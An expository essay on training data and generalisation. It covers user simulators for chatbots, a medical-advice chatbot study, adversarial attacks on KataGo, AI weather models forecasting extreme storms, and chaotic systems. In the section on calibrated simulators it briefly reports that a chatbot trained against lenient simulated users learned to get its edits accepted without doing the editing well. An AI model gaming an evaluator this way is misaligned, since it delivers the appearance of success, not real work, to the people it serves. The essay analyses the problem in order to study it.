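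People also react differently to the same chatbot. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of people who had worked on the same maths problem with the same model as tutor. In about a third of the pairs, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. A missing branch could therefore contain any of a range of answers, some more likely than others.

A user simulator is a program, usually a language model, that supplies these branches. It is given a goal hidden from the chatbot, such as booking a weekend in Rome for €400, then reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message. The chatbot can try any reply and get an answer, so its training data are on-policy. The two main kinds are role-playing simulators, which are ordinary chatbots told to behave like users, and fine-tuned simulators, which are language models trained further on messages that users wrote to chatbots.

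### What the chatbot and the simulator each get wrong

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved one theorem about training on fixed records and another about training against a simulator. Both concern a chatbot's return, the sum of its scores over a conversation of H turns. Each score is at most R.

For fixed records, let ε measure how much the new chatbot deviates from the one in the records. At each recorded point in a conversation, take every possible reply, find the difference between the probabilities that the two chatbots give it, and add up these differences. If the average total is ε at every turn, then

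difference in return ≤ R × ε × H(H + 1)/2.

The bound grows with the square of the number of turns because, as in driving, one deviation can affect every later turn. The bound limits the difference in both directions. A large ε can mean an improvement, because a chatbot that has learned better replies than the recorded ones also deviates from them. The theorem shows only that records of the old chatbot give no tight guarantee about the new one.

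Training against a simulator removes this gap, because the chatbot practises in the situations that its own replies lead to. The remaining gap comes from the simulator. Let δ be the same kind of total, this time comparing the simulator's probabilities for the user's next message with those of real users. For any given chatbot,

difference between return with people and return with the simulator ≤ R × δ × H(H + 1)/2.

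If people accept a suggested edit 60% of the time and the simulator accepts it 61% of the time, the probabilities of accepting and rejecting each differ by 0.01, so δ is 0.02. Over 10 turns, the bound is 0.02 × 55 × R = 1.1R, which is 11% of the maximum return of 10R. Over 50 turns it is 25.5R, or 51% of the maximum. (The percentage rises roughly in proportion to the length, not its square, because the maximum return also grows.)

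These percentages describe the worst case, in which every difference in the user's messages changes all later scores as much as possible and in the same direction. With δ at 0.02, one can pair real conversations with simulated ones so that a first difference has a 1% chance of appearing at each turn. After 50 turns, about 60% of the pairs would still be identical. Many of the others might end equally well, since a user who rejects an edit at turn 3 may accept a similar one at turn 5. The bound is a reason to check long conversations carefully, but it does not estimate the size of the gap.

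Wang and colleagues then trained a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, to edit documents with a user and to tutor students in maths. One copy learned from fixed conversations, and another practised with a role-playing simulator. A third practised with a "calibrated" simulator, which had extra training on 1,860 maths conversations or 16,028 editing conversations. The document score measures how closely the wording of the final text matches a target text, from 0 to 100.

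| Training | Maths problems solved | Document score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Role-playing simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the role-playing simulator improved the chatbot's maths but made its editing worse than no training. Wang and colleagues explain that such simulators tend to accept bad work, so a chatbot can learn to get its work accepted without doing the task well. Training with the calibrated simulator did not make editing worse. It beat training on fixed conversations by 0.8 points in editing and also beat the role-playing simulator in maths, but both differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

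No people took part in these tests. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user's side of the calibration data, which Wang and colleagues describe as human conversations. It also judged the maths answers and played the user in the final tests, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The results are consistent with the theorem, since the chatbot did better when the training user was closer to the test user, but they are not evidence that it would work better with people.

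### Simulated and real customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people. They used τ-bench, a test in which a chatbot works as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop. The agent can look up orders and bookings, and must follow company rules. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study people also played that role, following the same written instructions on 165 tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

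Zhou and colleagues gave each simulator a score out of 100, the average of six measures. Four compare behaviour, such as how politely customers write, how much information they give at once, how often they seem unsure, and how they react when something goes wrong. To compare two rates, they divided twice the smaller one by their sum. For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48%. The other two measures compare how often the agent succeeded on tasks of similar difficulty and how customers rated it in a survey afterwards.

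The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people with each other, the score was 92.7, so ordinary human variation explains less than a third of the best simulator's shortfall from 100. Newer or more capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

Simulated customers were more cooperative and more uniform than people, and less ready to object. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, did so in 1%. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those and took eight messages to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said without being asked again that it did not have the order number, and finished in three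 messages. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and offered an alternative.

This made the agent's work easier. According to the benchmark's automatic check, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations but would get about 36.

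The automatic check was a poor measure of success. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check failed, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those the check passed. One reason is that the check cannot detect when an agent has correctly refused a request that breaks company rules. Asking a simulated customer to rate the agent did not solve this problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale, and its likeness to a human higher by 55% of the scale.

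Zhou and colleagues also tried to make a simulator more realistic by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as they intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human benchmark also has limits because the participants were playing a role, and someone whose own flight is at stake may be less patient than a paid participant.

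### Realism depends on the purpose

An inflated success rate does little harm if the aim is only to rank chatbots. Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine chatbots about maths problems or documents they wanted to write. They then had GPT-4o play these users, using a profile of each person that included details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. The profiles raised the correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of ratings put the chatbots in the same order.

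This does not contradict the results from customer service, because a simulator that added ten points to every chatbot's rating would still rank the chatbots correctly. However, Dou and colleagues took the profiles from the same human conversations that the simulator then had to reproduce. Their results are therefore good evidence that a simulator can stand in for users whom developers have already observed, but weaker evidence that it can stand in for new users. The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations, and averaging cancels out many individual differences.

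Simulated users are easy to please outside customer service too. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to songwriting, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. The simulators praised the chatbot more than real users did, and most wrote far more. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a character suited to the task. Adding such characters also made the amount that role-playing simulators disclosed about themselves less realistic.

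UserLM, a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, was the closest match on most measures. It had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from the collection used to train it. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test it scored only 62.0, well below the best role-playing models. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's limited ability to follow complicated instructions. Its training conversations, in which people used ChatGPT for their own purposes, probably also included few customers with a list of conditions for changing a flight. A user simulator is a learned predictor, so like a chatbot, it can fail in situations its training data rarely covers.

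### Practice that people notice

A simulator can produce realistic messages without being useful for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested usefulness directly. They trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulator each copy was trained with. Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the copies side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

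The copy trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained model, which is no detectable improvement. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages won 58.1% against the untrained model and 57.3% against the first copy.

A developer who tested the role-play copy only on its own simulator would have expected much better results. AI judges gave it 88.5 out of 100 in those conversations, compared with 68.5 for the untrained model. With the fine-tuned simulator, it scored 72.9, while the copy trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues also tested a variant that began each practice conversation with a real user's first message. This copy fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grew longer, as one would expect if errors compound, but it did not do so with its own simulator.

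Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better chatbots on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, but more powerful role-playing simulators did not produce clearly better ones. When Suh and colleagues increased the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the chatbot's win rate against the untrained model rose from 68.4% to 75.0%. This contrast suggests that role-playing simulators are limited more by a lack of information about how users behave than by a lack of ability. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, but it had no clear advantage in maths or programming, where success depends less on working out what the user wants.

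An 8-point advantage in short writing tasks is modest, but it bears on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training data for conversation. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations that other people had with older chatbots in 2023 and 2024, yet new people preferred the replies of a chatbot trained against it. Those conversations were therefore representative enough to be useful, though far from complete.

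More recent work tries to model what users think as well as what they write. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write a private assessment of the chatbot's last reply, with a rating from 1 to 5, before writing the user's next message. Because nobody had recorded such thoughts, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer them from real conversations. It found criticism in 14% of users' later messages and praise in only 1%, so a constantly grateful simulator is unrealistic.

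Landgrebe and Smith objected that recordings leave out the listener's interpretation, and this is a practical attempt to supply it. It worked in part. On Dou and colleagues' conversations, the simulators' ratings correlated at about 0.4 with people's actual ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing simulators of the same sizes. Using the ratings as rewards more than halved the computation needed for training, because no separate judge had to score each reply. The resulting chatbot met 41.4% of the requirements in a set of tasks, compared with 40.5% for one trained on a role-playing simulator's ratings and 28.8% for the untrained model. An AI judge checked the requirements, so we don't yet know whether people would notice the difference.

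### Medical advice for the public

Errors in simulation matter more when people use chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

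When the researchers gave the models a complete scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

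The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, much less often than when tested alone. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and fewer than half of those users added more later. When a model did suggest a correct condition, many users left it out of their answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and users were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

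Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, whose results were better and less varied than those of people. Across models and scenarios, the simulated results correlated only weakly with the human ones, so they did not reliably rank the scenarios or identify those in which people would go wrong. Medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer.

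The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The participants were not ill, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. But the study shows a distribution shift that more medical knowledge would not remove. Exam questions and written scenarios supply the relevant facts, whereas members of the public have to decide which facts to mention.

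### A Go program with unlimited practice

The board game Go is a good test of whether more simulated practice can close any gaps left by earlier simulated practice, because a computer can simulate the board perfectly. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to lead KataGo into unfamiliar positions that it misjudges. These opponents do not play Go well in general, but one of them could win even when KataGo's search visited positions up to 10 million times before each move. A Go expert learned to beat several superhuman programs in the same way without a computer's help. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that people can easily learn to defend against this strategy, yet it won 97%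 of games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues examined three attempts at repair:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the troublesome positions to its training. The program then stopped losing to the original opponent. After further training against the repaired program, however, the opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the repair.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
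- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the original type was the cause. It had the same weakness.

The repairs made attacks harder, especially when KataGo had more time to search. But each handled the known examples better than variations on them, even variations that make little difference to a human player. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so its games are unlikely to reach the positions that both sides misjudge, and more self-play may not add them.

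Landgrebe and Smith could cite KataGo as evidence that excellent average performance does not guarantee good performance in unfamiliar situations. But Go is not a complex system in their sense, because it has fixed rules and a finite board, and nothing about it changes over time. Gaps in coverage can therefore arise without any of the features that they believe make conversation impossible to learn. KataGo also remains far stronger than people in ordinary games, because ordinary opponents seldom play into positions that expose its weaknesses. Some users of a public chatbot do seek out its weaknesses, and a simulator that imitates typical users will rarely reveal what those users can find.

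## Weather forecasting, where the same global state does not return

The atmosphere follows fixed physical laws, as Go follows fixed rules, but nobody can measure or simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith name the climate among the systems that elude mathematical modelling. Forecasting is a good test of their sampling argument because the atmosphere never returns to quite the same global state, so past records lack the states a model will have to forecast from. Each forecast can also be checked against the weather within days.

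### Waiting for the same weather to come back

The simplest way to forecast from past weather is to find an earlier day that looked like today and predict the weather that followed it. Meteorologists call such a pair of days analogues. In 1969, Edward Lorenz searched five years of upper-air maps of the Northern Hemisphere for analogues so that he could study how errors grow. He found many mediocre ones but no really good ones. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* explains that either state in a close pair is equivalent to the other plus a small error, so the speed at which the two diverge shows how fast a small forecast error would grow.

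Good matches are rare because many independent features of the weather have to agree at once. If each of N features has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough on a random past date, all of them agree with probability 1/10ᴺ, so a forecaster needs about 10ᴺ unrelated past states to expect one match. If the weather produces 100 unrelated states a year, matching three features requires ten years of records, and matching thirty requires 10²⁸ years. A hundred times as much data would allow only two more features. Doubling the precision would roughly halve each feature's chance of matching, which multiplies the record needed for thirty features by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

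Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, estimated that finding a good match over the whole Northern Hemisphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. Existing records can provide good matches only over small areas or in two or three features.

### Local relations repeated across the globe

Learned weather models forecast well from about forty years of data. They do not need a matching globe, because over a few hours the weather at one place depends mainly on the weather around it:

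weather at place i six hours from now = f(weather near i now, features of place i) + chance.

The function f is the same everywhere. Latitude and terrain are among its inputs, because the Earth's rotation and mountains affect the air differently from place to place.

If the thirty features are divided among ten regions, with three features each, and a region's next state depends only on its own three, then a match for one region takes about 1,000 examples. Every global state contains ten examples, one per region, so 100 global states are enough. That is one year of data instead of 10²⁸ years. The forecaster can then combine matches from ten different dates to forecast from a global state that has never occurred before.

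Real regions affect their neighbours. If each region also depends on the regions on either side, nine features have to match, and the requirement rises to a million years. Learned models avoid most of this requirement because they fit a smooth function instead of looking up matches. For instance, if f were a weighted sum of nine features, a few dozen examples would be enough to estimate the weights well. Locality therefore removes the need for full coverage only if we also make an assumption about the shape of f.

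Physics also limits how far away a cause can be and still affect local weather within a given time. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in six hours sound travels about 6,500 km and the fastest jet-stream winds about 2,150 km. Conversation has no such limit, since a remark can depend on anything either person has ever said or heard.

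The forty years of data also come partly from a physical model. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, so ECMWF runs a physical model and repeatedly corrects it towards the observations. This produces a complete map of the atmosphere for every time step, including places where nobody took a measurement. A model trained on ERA5 does not need to infer the weather from scattered readings, and it usually starts its forecasts from a similar map.

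### From a six-hour step to a fifteen-day forecast

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, August 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model. Its input is two maps of the atmosphere, one for now and one for six hours ago. Each map gives 84 quantities, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 13 heights, at about a million points spaced a quarter of a degree apart. The model outputs the same kind of map for six hours from now, together with the positions, wind speeds and sizes of any tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons).

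The model then takes its own output as input and repeats the step 60 times to reach 15 days. This assumes that the last two maps contain everything relevant about the past. The assumption works well for weather, though Landgrebe and Smith use the example of Mary and Jack to argue that a dialogue cannot be treated this way.

Random numbers enter at every step, so each run gives a different possible future. A standard forecast consists of 50 runs, and the model is fast enough to produce 1,000. During training it makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each quantity at each point. The loss compares them with the true value y:

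loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

If the true temperature is 30 °C and the forecasts are 26 and 28, the loss is ½(4 + 2) − ½ × 2 = 2, the distance from the truth to the nearer forecast. If the truth lies between the two forecasts, the loss is zero. Exaggerating the spread does not lower the average loss, because the model draws the forecasts independently, and both would often land far from the truth on the same side. The average loss is lowest when the forecasts vary exactly as much as the real outcomes do.

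Many earlier models were trained to minimise squared error instead, which is lowest on average when they forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, that mean is a weak storm spread over both paths.

Forty years contain about 58,000 six-hour steps. With a million points on each map, that makes roughly 60 billion local examples, although neighbouring points are so alike that far fewer are independent. After training the model on single steps, the developers trained it on chains of several steps, using its own outputs as inputs. This exposed it to its own small errors, much as DAgger did for cars. The developers also added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the maps.

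### Skill in recent hurricane seasons

For each test year, Alet and colleagues retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year. In 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of cyclone positions were off by 230 km on average. The average error was 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 runs of a physical model, and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. The new model also forecast wind speeds better than HAFS, a detailed physical model that the US government built for hurricanes. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the new model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier two-day ones.

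The model has done equally well in live use. The US National Hurricane Center found that the model beat the official forecast and every combination of models from two to five days ahead in the eastern Pacific in 2025, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the model was again ahead of the official forecasts of storms' paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

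In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models had first sent the storm towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the right area from the start. Results from whole seasons also favor DeepMind's model, and they are stronger evidence than a single storm. Meszaros quotes Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who used to advise the National Hurricane Center, who calls the model "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), forecasters at the center still issue the official forecast and rank the model among their best tools.

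All of these forecasts lay outside the training data under Landgrebe and Smith's union formula, because none of the global states had occurred before, yet the model beat the best alternatives. Forecasts lose skill within a few weeks, so Landgrebe and Smith can reply that they are only partial models. But a partial model that improves hurricane warnings by a day is adequate for that purpose.

Accurate forecasts of storm tracks are weaker evidence of how well a model predicts extremes. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are common in the training data even when the storm itself is exceptional.

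### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, could learn about strong storms from weak ones. A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. The team removed from the training data every map on which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), because lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. This removed 25% of the data, including roughly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the top three of the five classes of strength.

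They compared this version with one trained on all the data and another trained with the same number of maps removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested the versions on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all below 970 hPa, with 255 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster who relied on it would have expected a moderate category 3 storm instead of a category 5. Yet it forecast storm tracks, weaker storms and global weather as well as the others did, so the usual accuracy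 scores did not reveal the problem.

This version's training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low as those in tropical cyclones. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour. Wind and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm, and the examples from outside the tropics did not help with tropical cyclones.

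Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. Versions trained without those from the western Pacific, or without those from the North Atlantic, still forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without local examples did about as well as the version trained on all the data. FourCastNet therefore needed some strong tropical cyclones in its training data, but what it learned from them in one ocean carried over to another.

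A storm over Dubai in April 2024 is a natural example of the same effect. It brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across, while the highest such figure there in the training data was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun and colleagues (2026) found many similar storms with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms outside the Dubai area never brought more than 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

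This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another, since nobody had changed the data for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate from weak storms, because the altered data showed even the wettest air bringing no more than 30 mm of rain, rather than just leaving out the heavy rain. A model that could extrapolate would have learned that limit too.

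Training on similar events is also not always enough for a model to forecast extreme rainfall accurately. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm of rain, but for five later storms that each brought 90 mm or more, its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute these low forecasts partly to the smoothing of small-scale detail. Forecasts from FuXi, another learned model, are consistent with that explanation. FuXi forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when its maps were less blurred.

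### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts of unprecedented weather on a much larger scale. For each point on land and each month, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017 as the records. Counting each point and time separately, they found that the weather in 2020 broke 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physical forecast.

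The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

Most of these records were only local. A July temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so a model that applied one rule everywhere should often have predicted them well. The errors suggest that these models transferred less of what they learned between regions than one would hope from the cyclone and Dubai results.

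In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that the comparison was unfair. The learned models that Zhang and colleagues tested minimise squared error and so forecast an average, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Suppose a day has equal chances of reaching 36 °C and 40 °C, and the record is 39 °C. A model that minimises squared error would forecast the average, 38 °C, which is below the record, even if it had the odds right.

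This explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why their errors were larger on record days. In the example, the average is always 2 degrees too low when the temperature reaches 40 °C, so its root-mean-square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, is 2 degrees. A single run picked at random would be right half the time and 4 degrees too low the other half, which gives a larger error of 2.8 degrees. HRES must therefore have contained information about the records that the learned models lacked, or else have leaned towards extremes in general. To check for such a leaning, Zhang and colleagues looked only at cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast both forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

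In their own test, Wessel and colleagues compared two learned models that produce many runs, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with a physical forecast of the same type, ECMWF's ensemble, on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). They also counted the records that were hotter than every run in the forecast.

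| Forecast | Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | baseline | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble with statistical correction | 14% better | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% |

The learned models clearly beat the uncorrected physical ensemble. Part of their advantage came from faults in the ensemble that are easy to repair. After a simple correction based on past errors, the ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, but its Brier score was still worse.

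The result also depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. The table uses ECMWF's operational maps, which resemble the data that the two learned models saw last in training. ERA5 and those maps each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appear in both. The physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead when judged against ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a fairer test, because neither learned model trained on them directly. In that test, the learned models' Brier scores three days ahead were 7% to 10% better than the physical ensemble's, and about half of the records exceeded all the learned models' runs, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble.

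The evidence therefore favours the newer learned models for record heat, but by a smaller margin than the table suggests. It covers one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out extrapolation problems. It shows only that any such problems did not make these models worse than the physical ensemble.

### Warmer and colder climates

A change of climate affects the whole training distribution at once, but it does not change the laws of physics, so short forecasts should lose little skill. Sun and colleagues cite a study by Rackow and colleagues that found fairly robust skill. Rackow and colleagues started three learned models from simulated weather in a pre-industrial climate and in a future climate 2.9 °C warmer. The models still made skilful forecasts in both climates, but two of the three drifted towards present-day temperatures, becoming too warm in the pre-industrial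 climate and too cold in the future one.

Rackow and colleagues linked part of this drift to missing information about the oceans, sea ice and land surface. The same air temperature can lead to different weather over a warmer ocean, so the relation between input and output appears to change when a model's inputs omit the ocean. The spam filter had a similar problem when its inputs omitted a user's past orders.

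Drift matters more for climate emulators, learned models that researchers run for decades or centuries to estimate how often rare events occur. The removed-cyclone test suggests that these emulators may also be unable to produce storms stronger than those in their training data. If so, they will underestimate how often such storms occur, however long they run.

### Data, constraints and combinations

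More data have helped most when they supplied what earlier training data lacked. Global maps with points about 28 km apart blur the core of a cyclone and understate its winds, and models trained on them inherit these errors. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but its peak winds were still too weak, even after further training on ECMWF's operational maps. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from the database of observed storms, and its wind-speed error, measured over all its runs, was less than half that of GenCast or ECMWF's ensemble at many forecast lengths. This does not contradict the removed-cyclone test, because the database includes the strongest storms on record.

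There is less evidence so far that physical constraints help. In a real cyclone, the inward pressure force nearly balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis forces. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on strong storms. The version that forecast strong cyclones well was no more consistent with physics than the one that failed, so enforcing the balance might not have fixed the failed forecasts.

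Combining learned and physical models already improves cyclone forecasts. When Alet and colleagues added WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of models that the National Hurricane Center uses, track errors fell by 28% on average and wind speed errors by 6%. This helps because learned and physical models tend to make different errors. For wind speed several days ahead, the physical models' average was still more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

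None of this supplies storms that nobody has observed, but altering real ones can. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their simulation, it turned west instead, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other purposes.

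*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) explores another method, which uses a fast learned model to estimate which runs of a physical model are likely to reach an extreme, so that researchers can focus their computing time on those runs. The physical model still has to produce the extreme itself. Its equations don't limit storms to the strongest on record, although its approximations may also become less accurate for such extremes.

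## Chaotic systems with behaviour absent from the training record

Weather models learn much from local relations that recur across the globe, but when a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the data or the model caused the failure. Small simulated systems allow a cleaner test. Researchers choose the governing law and can start the system in any state, so they know exactly what the training data left out.

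The state space of a system is the set of all states it could be in. For a pendulum, each state consists of an angle and a speed. Many systems settle into a small part of their state space, called an attractor. An attractor may be a resting point, a repeating cycle or an irregular motion that never repeats. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. For a ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys, each valley floor is an attractor, and the ridge between them separates the two basins.

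A system is chaotic if tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially, even though the system stays within bounds. The Lyapunov time is the time a difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Even if a forecaster knows the system's law perfectly and measures the starting state to within a millionth of the attractor's width, the forecast is useless after about 14 Lyapunov times. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about seven more.

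Missing coverage is a separate problem from chaos. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, point out that if a system has only one attractor, a single long run is enough to specify its long-term behaviour, even if the system is chaotic. Existing methods learn such systems well. Even a non-chaotic system can be impossible to learn from data that come from the wrong part of its state space.

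### Two laws that fit the same data

Suppose a quantity x changes according to the law

dx/dt = x − x³,

where the left-hand side is the rate of change of x. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.375, so x rises, and at x = 2 it is −6, so x falls. Every run that starts above zero stays above zero and settles at 1, where the rate is zero. Runs that start below zero settle at −1.

A rival law is identical to the first at zero and above, but below zero it is dx/dt = x. The two formulas join smoothly, with the same value and slope at zero. After five units of time, a run that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998 under the first law but −14.8 under the rival law, where it continues towards minus infinity.

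If every recorded run starts above zero, both laws fit the data equally well. No number of additional runs of this kind, even perfectly measured, would distinguish them. A single accurate measurement of the rate at a negative x would, because at x = −0.5 the rate is −0.375 under one law and −0.5 under the other. Assuming symmetry would also be enough. If reversing the sign of x always reverses the sign of the rate, the law above zero determines the law below it, which rules out the rival. This assumption, like the one behind any generalisation, has to come from outside the data.

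This system is non-ergodic, like the random choice between two biased coins. The resulting gap in the training data matters only if someone uses the model to forecast runs below zero.

### Training in one basin and testing in another

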